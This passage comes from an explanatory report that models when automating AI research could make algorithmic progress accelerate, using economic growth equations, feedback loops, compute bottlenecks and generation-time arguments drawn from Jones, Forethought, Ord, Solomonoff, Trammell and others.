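where A is algorithmic efficiency, R is the amount of research effort at a given time, and c is a constant. Lambda (λ) describes what happens when more people work at once. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make twice as much progress a year. If λ is 0.5, they make only about 41 per cent more, because some of them duplicate each other's work. Economists call this the "stepping on toes" effect.

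Beta (β) describes how existing knowledge affects the next discovery. Its role is easier to see after dividing both sides by A:

growth rate of A = c × R^λ / A^β

If β is 0, a fixed number of researchers produces the same percentage growth every year. If β is 1, each doubling of efficiency halves the percentage growth that the same researchers produce. If β is negative, discoveries make further progress easier, so even a fixed number of researchers would produce faster and faster growth.

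When people do the research, efficiency grows at a constant rate if effort rises fast enough that R^λ grows as fast as A^β. Efficiency then grows r times as fast as effort, where r is λ divided by β. If r is 0.5 and the number of researchers rises by 10 per cent a year, efficiency rises by about 5 per cent a year. If the number of researchers stops rising, efficiency keeps rising, but its percentage growth falls towards zero. This is why long-run growth in Jones's model depends on population growth. It also means that decades of steady exponential progress are compatible with an r well below 1.

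### When AI systems do the research

AI could change this because a workforce of AI systems can grow as a result of its own discoveries. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) considers AI systems that can do every task in AI research, on a fixed number of chips. The condition for acceleration follows in four steps:

1. Each AI researcher needs a certain amount of computing power to run. When efficiency doubles, the same chips can run twice as many of them, so R is proportional to A.
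2. Putting A in place of R in Jones's equation gives dA/dt = c × A^λ × A^(1−β), where c now also covers the number of chips.
3. Adding the exponents gives dA/dt = c × A^(1+λ−β). This is the equation dA/dt = c × A^ε from the first section, with ε = 1 + λ − β.
4. Growth accelerates if ε is above 1. That requires λ to be greater than β, which means that r must be above 1.

Each doubling of efficiency multiplies the workforce's output by 2^λ and makes further percentage growth 2^β times as hard. If 2^λ is larger than 2^β, the next doubling takes less time than the last. The derivation assumes that algorithms that make AI systems more efficient to train also make them more efficient to run, by about the same factor.

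Forethought illustrates both sides of the threshold with an example in which each AI researcher writes one paper a month and the first doubling of efficiency takes two papers. Each later doubling takes three times as many papers as the one before in the slowing case, and one and a half times as many in the accelerating case.

| Doubling | AI researchers at work | Slowing case: papers needed | Slowing case: months | Accelerating case: papers needed | Accelerating case: months |
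|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 2nd | 2 | 6 | 3 | 3 | 1.5 |
| 3rd | 4 | 18 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 1.1 |
| 4th | 8 | 54 | 6.8 | 6.8 | 0.8 |

Progress gets harder in both cases. In the slowing case, r is about 0.63, since efficiency doubles each time the cumulative number of papers roughly triples. In the accelerating case, r is about 1.71 and the doubling times add up to eight months, so the model reaches a finite-time singularity at that point.

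Efficiency can still rise a lot within a year when r is below 1. Suppose efficiency is doubling every month when AI systems take over the research. If r is 0.7, the next four doublings take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days, so efficiency still rises about thirtyfold in ten months. This speed-up would be large but would not sustain itself. If r is 3, the next four doublings take 19, 12, 7.6 and 4.8 days, and infinitely many doublings would fit into three months.

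A fixed number of chips can presumably do only so much, so r must eventually fall towards zero. Forethought sees no good reason to expect the limit to be only slightly above the level of the first AI systems that can automate research, but nobody knows where it is. The form of the equation is also uncertain, and much of the evidence for it is indirect. For example, the cost of transistors and solar panels fell by a fairly steady percentage with each doubling of cumulative production. Forethought considers the equation one of the more likely sources of a mistake that would overturn its analysis.

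### Adding up the loops

Better algorithms let a laboratory run more copies of the same AI researcher and also make AI systems more capable. People may still do part of the work. Cunningham and colleagues represent this as a diagram in which each arrow has an elasticity. One arrow runs from efficiency to AI capability, and another from capability to new improvements in efficiency. The strength of this loop is the product of the two elasticities.

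Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1 per cent more efficiency makes AI systems 0.8 per cent more capable, and that 1 per cent more capability adds 0.5 per cent to the yearly improvement in algorithms. The strength of this loop is 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. Existing knowledge also affects new discoveries directly, and 1 − β represents this effect in Jones's equation. If the direct effect is 0.5, the total is 0.9, which is below 1, so percentage growth falls. If AI becomes more useful in research and the effect of capability on algorithmic improvement rises from 0.5 to 0.7, the total is 1.06 and growth accelerates.

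Elasticities multiply along a loop, so a single weak link weakens the whole loop. The loops themselves add, so several can together produce acceleration even when none could alone. The same rule applies to Forethought's case, where efficiency raises the number of AI researchers one for one and their number affects discovery with elasticity λ, so the loops sum to λ + (1 − β).

The same condition can be written as r × x > 1, where x is the percentage by which total research effort rises when efficiency rises by 1 per cent. If AI systems do all the research and only their number matters, x is 1. If people still do most of it, x may be 0.3, and r would have to be above 3.3. So while people remain important to the work, an estimate of r above 1 from past research is not enough to predict acceleration. Full automation doesn't guarantee acceleration either, since β can still be greater than λ.

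### Narrow capabilities and growth spurts

Cunningham and colleagues separate narrow capabilities, which help to improve algorithms, from broad capabilities, which are useful in the rest of the economy. Only the narrow ones feed back into AI research, so algorithmic efficiency could in principle improve at an accelerating rate while AI systems became only gradually better at most other work.

Whether broad capabilities also accelerate depends on how much they gain from each improvement in algorithms. If one doubling of algorithmic efficiency makes AI systems 50 per cent better at practical work, the next 20 per cent and the one after that 5 per cent, then broad progress may not speed up even if the doublings come faster and faster. Gains could shrink like this if practical skills depend on data that better algorithms can't replace.

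Cunningham and colleagues think that a narrow acceleration is more likely than a broad one in the near term. It would probably cover tasks whose results are easy to check, such as optimising algorithms and much of mathematics and programming. It could also spread to other tasks. For example, a narrow system might discover a way of learning from far fewer examples, which would help with almost everything.

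Even within AI research, some parts will benefit more than others. Suppose that training a model takes 100 units of computing power, 50 for each of two necessary processes, and that AI can improve only one of them. Cutting that process from 50 units to 5 reduces the total to 55. Even cutting it to zero would leave a total of 50, so overall efficiency can at most double. A 1 per cent improvement in the process raises overall efficiency by 0.5 per cent when it uses 50 of the 100 units, but by only about 0.09 per cent once it uses 5 of 55.

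This is why Cunningham and colleagues expect temporary growth spurts. The sum of the loops falls as the improved process becomes a smaller part of the cost, and progress stalls unless AI also starts to help with the other process. A low ceiling on improvement has a similar effect. A program that already uses half of a chip's theoretical speed can only get twice as fast, and AlphaDev's three-item sort is probably close to its own limit.

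AI is likely to help first with improvements that take few resources to test, such as making a model run faster, and later with those that take many, such as new neural network designs. A few years of rising growth could therefore be a temporary speedup in the parts of research that are easiest to automate.

### Networks of research and the wider economy

In the models described so far, only algorithmic efficiency accumulates. But better chips help software research, better software helps engineers to design chips, and both make money that companies can spend on more computing power. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin, Houlden and Korinek, 2026) develops a general theory of networks of such feedbacks, with AI as one sector in a wider economy.

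Suppose that, in a network of two sectors, 1 per cent better software raises the yearly improvement in software by 0.6 per cent, and that chips have the same effect on their own improvement. Neither sector can accelerate alone, because 0.6 is below 1. Now suppose that 1 per cent better chips also add 0.5 per cent to the yearly improvement in software, and that better software does the same for chips. If both sectors get 1 per cent better, the yearly improvement in each rises by 1.1 per cent, so the network as a whole accelerates.

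Links between fields of research can prevent a slowdown only if they form a closed loop. If better chips speed up software research but better software doesn't speed up chip research, chip progress slows as it would alone. Software progress gets a temporary boost from chips, then slows too.

Real links differ in strength, so a simple sum like 0.6 + 0.5 isn't enough. Davidson and colleagues put all the elasticities in a table that shows how each accumulating input affects the growth of every input, including itself. They then find the mix of percentage gains that keeps its proportions when the table is applied once. The factor by which that mix grows or shrinks is the table's dominant eigenvalue. The network accelerates if the eigenvalue is above 1, and in the two-sector example it is 1.1.

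Cunningham and colleagues use this result to add money to their model. More capable AI raises economic output, which pays for more computing power and produces more data, and these make AI more capable again. Output can stand for a whole country's production or for the revenue of a single AI company. The new condition adds up three channels:

- the research loop, in which capable AI finds better algorithms
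- a loop in which income pays for the computing power and data used to train AI systems
- a loop in which income pays for the computing power used in research, both for experiments and for running AI researchers

If these contribute, say, 0.7, 0.2 and 0.15, the total is 1.05 and growth accelerates, although growth from the research loop alone would slow down. The training loop doesn't depend on better algorithms. In theory, it could accelerate growth by itself if AI earned enough money and extra computing power improved AI enough.

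This claim differs from Forethought's, which assumes a fixed number of chips, because here the loop generates money to buy more. Someone could consistently reject a software-only explosion and still expect acceleration through investment, though probably slower, since new data centres and chip factories take time to build.

The money channels are also the least certain part of the model. Cunningham and colleagues assume that 1 per cent more output leads to 1 per cent more growth in computing power and data. But AI companies now pay for much of their computing power with money from investors, who consider expectations as well as revenue. Spending on AI may also grow too fast for the economy to support.

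### When experiments run short

AI research needs experiments as well as ideas, and experiments take computing power. If AI systems suggest a thousand times as many ideas but the number of chips stays the same, each idea gets a thousandth of the computing time. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, ask whether more thinking can make up for having less computing time per idea.

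The answer depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace another. More exactly, it is the percentage by which a cost-minimising company changes the ratio of two inputs when their relative price changes by 1 per cent. If it is zero, the company needs both in fixed proportions, as a bicycle maker needs two wheels for every frame.

The table shows a hypothetical laboratory with a fixed amount of computing power for experiments. Thinking and computing power have equal weight, and research effort starts at 1. The last column assumes that AI systems can replace human researchers completely.

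| Elasticity of substitution | Effort with 100 times the thinking | Effort with 10,000 times the thinking | Condition for explosive growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.98 | 2.00 | β below 0 |
| 1 | 10 | 100 | r above 2 |
| 2 | 30 | 2,550 | r above 1 |

If the elasticity is above 1, enough thinking can always make up for a shortage of experiments, and the condition is the same as in Forethought's case. If it is exactly 1, more thinking always helps, but by less, so r has to be higher, by an amount that depends on the weight of computing power.

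If the elasticity is below 1, effort has a ceiling (2 in the top row), so explosive growth requires a negative β. But with a negative β, a fixed team of people would also have produced explosive growth without AI, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible.

A ceiling can still leave room for a large one-off speed-up. With equal weights and an elasticity of 0.9, research effort could rise about 500-fold before the lack of computing power stopped it, although getting close to that limit would take an enormous amount of thinking. The table is therefore a better guide to whether acceleration can last than to the first few years.

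Whitfill and Wu also consider a version of their model in which only experiments close to the size of the leading models are informative. Each useful experiment then needs more computing power as laboratories train larger models. Better algorithms don't help, because they raise the efficiency of the experiments and of the final training run by the same factor. The same company data give an elasticity above 1 in one version and below 1 in the other, so it remains unclear which is right.

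Forethought gives several reasons why a shortage of computing power might not stop progress. One is that better algorithms reduce the computing power each experiment needs, so that researchers might eventually run experiments at the scale of GPT-3 on a laptop. This is a strong reply if such experiments remain informative. Both thinking and experiments would then increase with efficiency, and r above 1 would again be the condition for acceleration, whatever the elasticity. But if only experiments near the frontier are informative, most of this advantage disappears.

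Researchers can also learn about large models from small ones. OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the computing power. This makes a shortage of computing power less severe, but Whitfill and Wu point out that it doesn't affect the condition for an explosion if the ability to extrapolate from small models stays the same. A laboratory that can always learn from experiments a thousandth of the size gets a one-time thousandfold increase in the number it can run. To sustain acceleration, AI systems would have to keep getting better at extrapolating.

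Forethought also expects AI researchers to design better experiments, catch errors in them before they run, and stop each one as soon as the result is clear. They might concentrate on methods that need little computing power, such as writing better instructions for a model. These ideas are plausible, but they may not make up for losing the growth in chips that drove past progress. Each increase in computing power let researchers look for easy discoveries at a scale nobody had tried before. With a fixed number of chips, they would run out of these easy discoveries, so r could be lower than past research suggests.

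Training may run into a similar limit. Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme case in which capability equals training computing power, T, multiplied by the smaller of A and T. If T is 10, raising A from 1 to 10 raises capability from 10 to 100, and raising A further has no effect. Past progress does seem to have favoured large models, perhaps because researchers knew that computing power was growing and looked for methods that would benefit from it. If that growth stopped, they would have more reason to look for methods that work at a fixed scale, and might find them.

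### Many weak researchers and one strong one

Jones's equation represents all research effort as one number, so enough weak researchers can always replace a strong one. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, objects that this implies some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. The equation also implies that a laboratory could make up for the weaknesses of its AI systems by running more copies, even if no copy could do some necessary part of the work.

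Tadepalli replaces the single number with a large set of research tasks, all of them necessary. Capability is the share of these tasks that AI can do. Efficiency is how much work AI does on those tasks per unit of computing power. People have to do the tasks AI can't, but they can concentrate on them once AI has taken over the others.

Suppose AI can do nine-tenths of research tasks, and the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.5. Even with unlimited copies of the AI, research output can't be more than 100 times what people would produce alone, because people still have to do the last tenth. Now suppose that the available chips can run only the equivalent of nine AI researchers for each human one. Output then can't be more than ten times the human level, even if AI can do almost every task. Automating more tasks doesn't create more AI researchers, so the existing ones have to be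 divided among more tasks.

Sustained acceleration therefore needs progress in both. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that AI can't do hold everything up. If only capability improves, there aren't enough AI researchers to keep up with the growing difficulty of discovery. In the model, efficiency rises as A^η and the share of tasks that only people can do falls as A^(−μ), where A now stands for the general level of AI technology. With σ for the elasticity of substitution between tasks, an explosion requires both

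λ × η > β and λ × μ > (1 − σ) × β

Each inequality amounts to requiring that a version of r be above 1. For efficiency, r is the number of times the work done per unit of computing power doubles each time cumulative research effort doubles. For capability, it is the number of times the ceiling imposed by human-only tasks doubles. The smaller r determines what happens in the long run. AI never has to take over every task, as long as the share that only humans can do shrinks fast enough.

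Tadepalli estimates that efficiency is the more likely bottleneck. In his baseline, the cost of running AI systems at a fixed level of performance falls about 2.5-fold each year while research staff grows about 2.4-fold, so the returns to efficiency research are only just above 1.

Capability seems to be improving much faster than it needs to. Tadepalli measures it by the time horizon of AI systems, which is the length of task, in human working time, that they complete with a 50 per cent success rate. This horizon has doubled about every four months since 2023, and he attributes nearly half of the growth to better software. From an estimate of how research work is distributed between short and long tasks, he finds that each doubling automates about 60 per cent of the remaining work. Better software alone would then cut the share of work that only humans can do to roughly a third of its previous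 level each year. Because people can concentrate on the remaining work, the ceiling rises much faster still.

When Tadepalli varies all the inputs within their plausible ranges, efficiency has the lower returns in 80 per cent of his simulations, and both conditions hold in 49 per cent. He warns that the 49 per cent figure is not the probability of an explosion, because it depends on the ranges he chose. The finding about efficiency is more robust, because it only requires comparing the two returns.

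The model still relies heavily on the assumption that the length of a task determines whether AI can do it. If some short tasks, such as deciding which idea to pursue, are unusually hard for AI, a longer time horizon would overstate how much research AI can take over, and capability could still be the bottleneck. The model also leaves out computing power for experiments, so a shortage of experiments could prevent an explosion even when both of the model's conditions hold.

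Tadepalli also treats better work on a task as equivalent to cheaper work. If an AI system chose research directions far better than any person, Tadepalli would count it only as a more efficient worker on that task. The objection about the students and Radford therefore still applies within each task, though Tadepalli finds the assumption easier to accept for single tasks than for research as a whole.

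## What stacked levels and shorter cycles do to growth

Engineers could keep adding loops above EvoX's fixed outer loop, each improving the one below it. To see how each extra level affects growth, we can apply Jones's equation once per level, treating the level above as the research effort.

### A stack of improvers

Suppose the top level never changes, and each level below it improves at the rate

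dX/dt = (level above)^λ × X^(1−β)

where X is the level's own efficiency. In the long run, every level then grows as a power of time. If the level above grows as t^D, the level below it grows as t^d, where

d = (λ × D + 1) / β

We can check this by substituting t^D and t^d into the equation. The left side then grows as t^(d−1) and the right side as t^(λD + d − βd). These match only if βd = λD + 1. The fixed top level has degree 0, so the formula gives the degree of each level below it in turn.

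| Improving levels below the fixed one | Degree if λ = 0.5, β = 1 (r = 0.5) | Degree if λ = 1, β = 1 (r = 1) | Degree if λ = 1, β = 0.5 (r = 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 2 | 6 |
| 3 | 1.75 | 3 | 14 |
| 4 | 1.875 | 4 | 30 |
| One level that improves itself | 2 | exponential growth | singularity |

Each extra level adds r times as much to the degree as the previous level did. With r = 0.5, the additions are 1, 0.5, 0.25, ..., so the bottom level would grow more slowly than t² even with a thousand levels. People who kept generalising their methods of generalisation would gain almost nothing after the first few levels. With r = 2, the additions are 2, 4, 8, 16, ..., and the degree rises without limit as levels are added.

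Even so, a stack with a finite number of levels always ends up growing more slowly than an exponential. A quantity proportional to t^30 doubles whenever the elapsed time rises by about 2.3 per cent, so it takes under three months to double in year 10 but more than two years in year 100.

High levels also take a while to have much effect. In the middle column, if every level starts at 1, the bottom level reaches 2 after a year in a one-level stack and only 2.7 in a four-level stack. After five years, it reaches 6 and 65 respectively.

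### Closing the loop

In the middle column, the bottom level of a four-level stack equals 1 + t + t²/2 + t³/6 + t⁴/24, and each further level adds the next term of the series for e^t. A single level that improves itself follows dX/dt = X, so it grows exactly as e^t, which a stack would need infinitely many levels to match. This is the appeal of self-reference in systems such as Hyperagents.

For other values, replacing the level above with X gives dX/dt = X^(1+λ−β), so the threshold is again r = 1. When r is below 1, the self-improving system grows as t to the power 1/(β − λ), which is the limit that the stack approaches. When r is above 1, growth becomes infinite at a fixed date. In the right-hand column, with every level starting at 1, the bottom of the stack reaches 4 after two years with one improving level, 11 with two and 26 with three. A self-improving system would have become infinite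 by then.

No finite stack can do that. The top level is constant, so the level below it has a finite value at every date. That level supplies finite effort to the next one down, which therefore stays finite too, and so on to the bottom. (If β were negative, a single level could become infinite under a constant improver, but only because its own discoveries would make its next ones easier, and that is a loop as well.)

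The levels in a real loop probably have different r values. For example, a loop might have three levels with r values of 2, 2 and 0.2, where each level improves the next and the last improves the first. When one level grows at a steady percentage rate, the level it improves settles at r times that rate. Growth of 10 per cent at the level with the low r supports 20 per cent at the next level and 40 per cent at the one after that. But that 40 per cent supports only 8 per cent at the level with the low r, so growth slows. Multiplying the r values gives the same answer in one step, since 2 × 2 × 0.2 = 0.8, which is below 1.

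One weak level can therefore stop the acceleration even when the others are well above the threshold. But strong levels can also make up for a weak one, because the levels of a loop pass their gains on to one another. If the low value rose from 0.2 to 0.3, a 10 per cent gain would come back as 12 per cent, and growth would accelerate. In Tadepalli's model, by contrast, a high return to capability can't make up for a low return to efficiency, because the same research needs both.

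The product rule is a special case of the eigenvalue test that Davidson and colleagues use for networks of research. In the earlier example of software and chips, λ is 0.5 and β is 0.4 in both sectors, so each r is 1.25 and the product is about 1.56, which is above 1, as expected. Their own simulation, which they calibrate to trends in AI progress, has very unequal sectors, with full automation of software research and only 5 per cent automation elsewhere. It still produces a singularity within six years.

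### Faster than exponential, without a singularity

All these equations raise efficiency to a fixed power, and with a fixed power above 1, growth always ends in a singularity. The philosopher Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, shows that other equations allow faster-than-exponential growth without one. (His r is the power itself, 1 + λ − β, rather than λ divided by β.)

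His test is to add up the time that each step takes. If A grows by A² a year, as in the earlier example of a finite-time singularity, each doubling takes half as long as the last and all of them fit into one year. If A instead grows by A × log A a year, with natural logarithms, it takes about 0.69 years to get from 10 to 100, another 0.69 to reach 10,000 and another 0.69 to reach 100 million. In this pattern, called double-exponential growth, the number of zeros doubles at regular intervals, so A doubles faster and faster but is finite at every date.

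The roboticist Hans Moravec had already explored this border in *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (2003). He found that growth at the rate x² becomes infinite at time 1, and growth at the rate x^1.01 does so at time 100. Bringing the power closer to 1 delays the singularity but never removes it. Growth at the rate x × (1 + log x) has no singularity, but squaring the factor in brackets brings it back at time 1.

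In Ord's example of how a logarithm might arise, A is the number of AI researchers, and each one's contribution grows with the logarithm of A because they learn a little from one another. Together they would increase A at a rate proportional to A × log A. He admits that this is a narrow target, since duplicated work or harder discoveries could easily push growth below it. The target becomes much wider once the model allows for the time each improvement takes.

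### When improvements come in rounds

The equations so far assume that every improvement immediately helps with the next one. In practice, a laboratory has to design, train, test and deploy an AI system before that system can do research. Ord therefore treats the loop as a series of rounds, each with its own generation time.

Suppose each round adds A² to A, rounds last a year, and A starts at 1. A is then 2 after one year, 6 after two, 42 after three, 1,806 after four and about 3.3 million after five. This is much faster than exponential growth, but if A instead grew continuously at a rate of A² per year, it would become infinite at the end of the first year. If rounds have a fixed length, no formula for the gains can produce a singularity, because only finitely many rounds fit in before any date and each one adds a finite amount.

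Rounds could also get shorter. Ord proves that A becomes infinite by a fixed date if and only if two conditions hold:

- The lengths of all the rounds add up to a finite time.
- A passes every finite level if the rounds go on for ever.

A singularity requires both that infinitely many rounds fit into a finite time and that A grows without limit. If the rounds last a year, half a year, a third of a year and so on, their total length is infinite, so there is no singularity even if every round multiplies A by 2 to the power A. If the first round lasts a year and each later round is half as long as the one before, infinitely many rounds fit into two years. But if the gains also halve, so that A starts at 1 and gains 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, A never exceeds 2.

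Progress can still be fast when these conditions fail. In Ord's example, A starts at 1 and every round multiplies it by 2^A. After four rounds, which take just over two years, A has more than 600 digits. He compares this with a loop that does have a singularity, in which round n lasts 1/n^1.01 years and adds only 1/n to A. That loop takes about a century to get there, and after fifty years A is still only about 70. The theorem describes a process's eventual behaviour, which may have little to do with how fast it moves in the years people care about.

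### Solomonoff's shrinking doubling times

In *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (1985), the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff gave an early example of shrinking rounds. The cost of computing was then halving about every four years. He argued that the halving time would drop to two years once there were as many artificial computer scientists as human ones.

In Ord's simpler version, AI systems do all the work of making computers faster, and they run on those computers. The doublings then take two years, one year, six months and so on, as in Yudkowsky's 1996 example, with a singularity after four years.

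If each doubling took 50 per cent more thinking than the last, rather than the same amount, rounds would shrink by a quarter each time instead of a half, and the whole series would take eight years. If each doubling took twice as much thinking as the last, every round would last two years and growth would be exponential.

Solomonoff's own model also includes money. The research community grows as people buy AI computers, and the computing power that a dollar buys grows at a percentage rate proportional to the community's size. He starts from the point when machines equal to the whole human research community cost $100 million. Spending $100 million a year then leads to a singularity after about four and a half years, $10 million a year after about 11, and $1 million a year after about 21 and a half. Cutting the budget a hundredfold makes the wait less than five times as long, because most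 of the growth comes from the feedback between the community's size and the computing power a dollar buys.

He wrote that infinities in science usually mean that the equations stop being valid near that point, and he predicted a hundredfold or greater increase in the 11-year case rather than an infinite one. Sandberg (2009), in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, similarly argues that an equation with a singularity can still describe growth well for a limited period.

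World population is a good example. Li, Gao and colleagues (2026) recount in *The Singularity Has a Distribution* that in 1960 three researchers fitted a hyperbola to two thousand years of population data, and the curve became infinite on Friday 13 November 2026. The equation summarised a long stretch of accelerating growth quite well, but according to Sandberg, population stopped following it around 1970, more than fifty years before the singularity.

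### Why a minimum generation time matters

Ord thinks it very unlikely that generation times can get arbitrarily close to zero. Some feedback loops in AI are slow. Developing a successor to the machines that print the most advanced chips takes decades, and developing better methods for the main training run takes months. An AI system can rewrite its scaffold, the software that gives it tools and instructions, in seconds. But a loop that changes only the scaffold would probably run out of improvements soon, because the underlying model stays the same.

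Suppose each round raises A by 50 per cent, and rounds get shorter until they reach a minimum of one month. Growth accelerates while the rounds are shrinking, then settles at a constant rate of about 130-fold a year, so the speed-up is huge but one-off. A minimum round length always rules out a singularity, but it ends acceleration only if the percentage gain per round also stops rising. In the example where each round adds A², the percentage gain keeps rising, so growth accelerates even though every round lasts a year.

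Ord finds a constant percentage gain per round quite plausible. In that case, he expects progress to start as exponential growth at the speed of human research, then accelerate as AI shortens the rounds. Once the rounds can't get any shorter, progress would settle into much faster exponential growth, and it would finally level off as A approaches some upper limit. Even a constant tenfold speed-up would produce a decade of human-speed progress every year, so a slower kind of growth is not necessarily safe.

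In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, the economist Philip Trammell (2026) argues that even an enormous number of AI researchers couldn't shorten the generation time further, because some steps have to wait for others. No number of today's engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they have to find improvements, install them and test them, probably several times over. Training an AI system also involves computations that depend on earlier ones. More chips let a laboratory run more experiments at once, but each experiment takes as long as before unless the chips or methods get faster.

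Trammell adds to the usual model a limit on how much research effort can be useful at one time. Better tools for dividing and coordinating work raise this limit. If they raise it as fast as the supply of AI researchers grows, the usual threshold for an explosion still applies. If they raise it more slowly, but still faster than technology itself advances, a slower explosion still occurs. If they raise it only enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automation increases the growth rate but doesn't make it rise indefinitely.

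Solomonoff was more optimistic about coordination. In an afterthought to his paper, he argued that making a machine n times as large would make it much more than n times as productive, because its parts could share all their information in full detail. Human scientists can share only what they can put into words. Trammell agrees that AI systems may be much easier to coordinate than people, and expects that this could bring a large one-time gain. But that gain would raise the limit on coordination without removing it, and a fast-growing population of AI researchers could eventually reach the new limit.

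### Delays turn a loop back into a stack

Researchers can also model the time that improvements take by adding a delay to the continuous equation, so that progress today depends on the AI system of, say, six months ago. Research in each six-month period then relies on AI developed in the previous period, which in turn relied on AI from the period before that. The loop effectively becomes a stack that gains one level every six months.

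This explains why, as Li and colleagues prove, A never becomes infinite with a fixed delay and r above 1, but in the long run its logarithm is multiplied by r during each delay. The degrees in the stack with r = 2 follow nearly the same pattern: 2, 6, 14 and 30 are each a little more than twice the last. With the r of 1.386 that Li and colleagues use for illustration and a six-month delay, the number of digits in A would double about every 13 months. The delay therefore removes the singularity, but r = 1 still separates accelerating growth from slowing growth.

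In *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, Burtsev (2026) combines a delay with research that gets harder as AI approaches a frontier. A small improvement makes future research more productive, although some of the gain may be lost in testing and deployment, but it also makes the next improvement harder to find. The recursive reproduction number is the ratio of the first effect to the second, with capability measured on a logarithmic scale. If it is above 1, small improvements lead to larger ones in later rounds, and if it is below 1, their effects fade.

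If both effects have constant strength, this ratio is λ divided by β, which is r. (Burtsev uses the letters r and β for other quantities.) In his model, the effect of a small improvement can multiply by at most the reproduction number during each delay, however many people and chips a laboratory adds. With a reproduction number of 1.5 and a delay of six months, the effect grows at most 2.25-fold in a year. Faster growth would require a shorter delay or stronger feedback.

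The strengths don't stay constant, though. As capability approaches the frontier, each step gets harder without limit, so the reproduction number eventually falls below 1. The table shows five of Burtsev's scenarios, all with invented feedback strengths. He places artificial general intelligence (AGI) halfway to the frontier and superintelligence four-fifths of the way there. He sets the speed of research so that AGI takes 24 years without feedback.

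| Strength of feedback | Highest reproduction number | Years to AGI | Further years to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 24.0 | 72.0 |
| 0.5 | 0.18 | 21.4 | 52.8 |
| 3 | 1.06 | 12.9 | 11.8 |
| 6 | 2.1 | 8.4 | 2.7 |
| 15 | 5.3 | 4.5 | 0.45 |

At a feedback strength of 0.5, feedback never becomes self-amplifying, yet superintelligence arrives about 22 years sooner than it would without feedback. At a strength of 3, the reproduction number rises only briefly and slightly above 1, but AGI takes little more than half as long. Feedback can therefore save a lot of time even when it is below the threshold or barely above it. In the strongest case, superintelligence follows AGI in less than six months, but progress then slows because there is less left to discover. A new approach to AI could expand what there is to discover and start another period of amplification.

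Burtsev had no direct estimates of how strong the feedback is or how quickly research gets harder, so he chose values that would produce different kinds of behaviour. The resulting dates are not forecasts. Ord reaches his conclusion about generation times without assuming any particular frontier. Burtsev's model adds a reason why acceleration might end even if rounds could always get shorter.

Burtsev also considers several laboratories that learn from one another. As with linked software and chip sectors, the group can be above the threshold even if every member would be below it alone. In one scenario, three laboratories that share a lot get from AGI to superintelligence in 2.8 years, compared with 6.1 years for three that share little, even though the laboratories that share more put in 20 per cent less research effort. A study of one company could therefore miss a feedback loop that runs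 across the industry.

### The same progress on different scales

Whether progress looks linear or exponential depends on the measure, as it does with chess ratings. *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (Moravec, 1999) models computer speed as the exponential of total knowledge, because each discovery multiplies the benefits of the others. While people add knowledge at a steady pace, knowledge grows linearly and computer speed grows exponentially.

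Moravec then assumes that the computers produce the knowledge, at a rate proportional to their speed. Knowledge and speed now become infinite on the same date, but knowledge grows much more slowly and is only about 14 when speed reaches a million. Ord generalises this point to any two measures that can only grow without limit together. Either both have a singularity or neither does, even when only one of them grows faster than exponentially.

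Other pairs of measures disagree even about whether growth becomes infinite on a particular date. Suppose an AI system makes mistakes at random, on average one every 100 hours. It then completes about 99.0 per cent of one-hour tasks without a mistake. If the average time between mistakes doubles to 200 hours, the success rate rises to about 99.5 per cent. Even if the time between mistakes became infinite on a particular date, the success rate would only reach 100 per cent.

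Ord thinks the time horizon Tadepalli uses has a similar problem. A system with an infinite time horizon would be perfectly reliable on the kinds of tasks in the test, but it might still be poor at learning from few examples or at creative work. Algorithmic efficiency is a better measure of how many AI researchers a laboratory can run, but even unlimited efficiency might not help much with tasks whose answers are hard to check. A singularity in any of these measures would not by itself imply unlimited intelligence.

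### Why a few rounds can't settle the long run

Suppose a laboratory has a good measure of progress and finds that its elasticity is above 1 over the range covered. If a fixed power law held, that would be enough to predict a singularity. Without that assumption, the laboratory can't be certain what will happen at levels of capability that no system has reached. Growth could accelerate until efficiency is a thousand times higher and then slow down, or look slow for years before it accelerates. Ord treats an elasticity above 1 as some evidence for an explosion and one below 1 as some evidence against it, but he thinks neither is conclusive.

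A rising growth rate doesn't necessarily lead to a singularity. Ord imagines a measure that grows by 10 per cent in one month, 20 per cent in the next and 30 per cent in the one after. If the rate kept rising by ten percentage points each month, the measure would grow faster than exponentially but never reach a singularity.

Even a model's dates can depend on a detail of wording. Li and colleagues use an elasticity of 1.39 and a doubling time of 4.5 months to work out when growth becomes infinite. If the first doubling actually takes 4.5 months, the answer is 19 months. If 4.5 months is instead how long a doubling would take at the starting percentage growth rate, the answer is about 17 months. It is less than 12 if the doubling time assumes that the starting absolute gain per month stays constant.

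They also calculate how much data an observer would need to tell acceleration from steady growth. In their model, ideas arrive at random and each raises efficiency by the same percentage. The observer sees every idea arrive, knows the initial rate of discovery, and must decide whether that rate is constant or rises by a known amount with each idea. With the same elasticity of 1.39 and a 5 per cent chance of error either way, their formula gives about 130 ideas if each raises efficiency by 1 per cent. By then, efficiency has risen more than threefold. If each idea raises efficiency by 10 per cent, about 29 ideas are enough, but by then efficiency has risen about 16-fold.

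Real observers know much less than this. They see papers and product releases, not every useful idea, and they don't know in advance how quickly discoveries would speed up. The problem is worst near the threshold, where Burtsev finds that newly self-amplifying progress can look like an ordinary speed-up. Ord suggests requiring the leading AI companies to report their generation times, especially for the main training run and for later training on tasks with checkable answers. These reports would show whether generation times are still shrinking, which a chart of capabilities can't show on its own.

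## Estimates of returns from the record of past research

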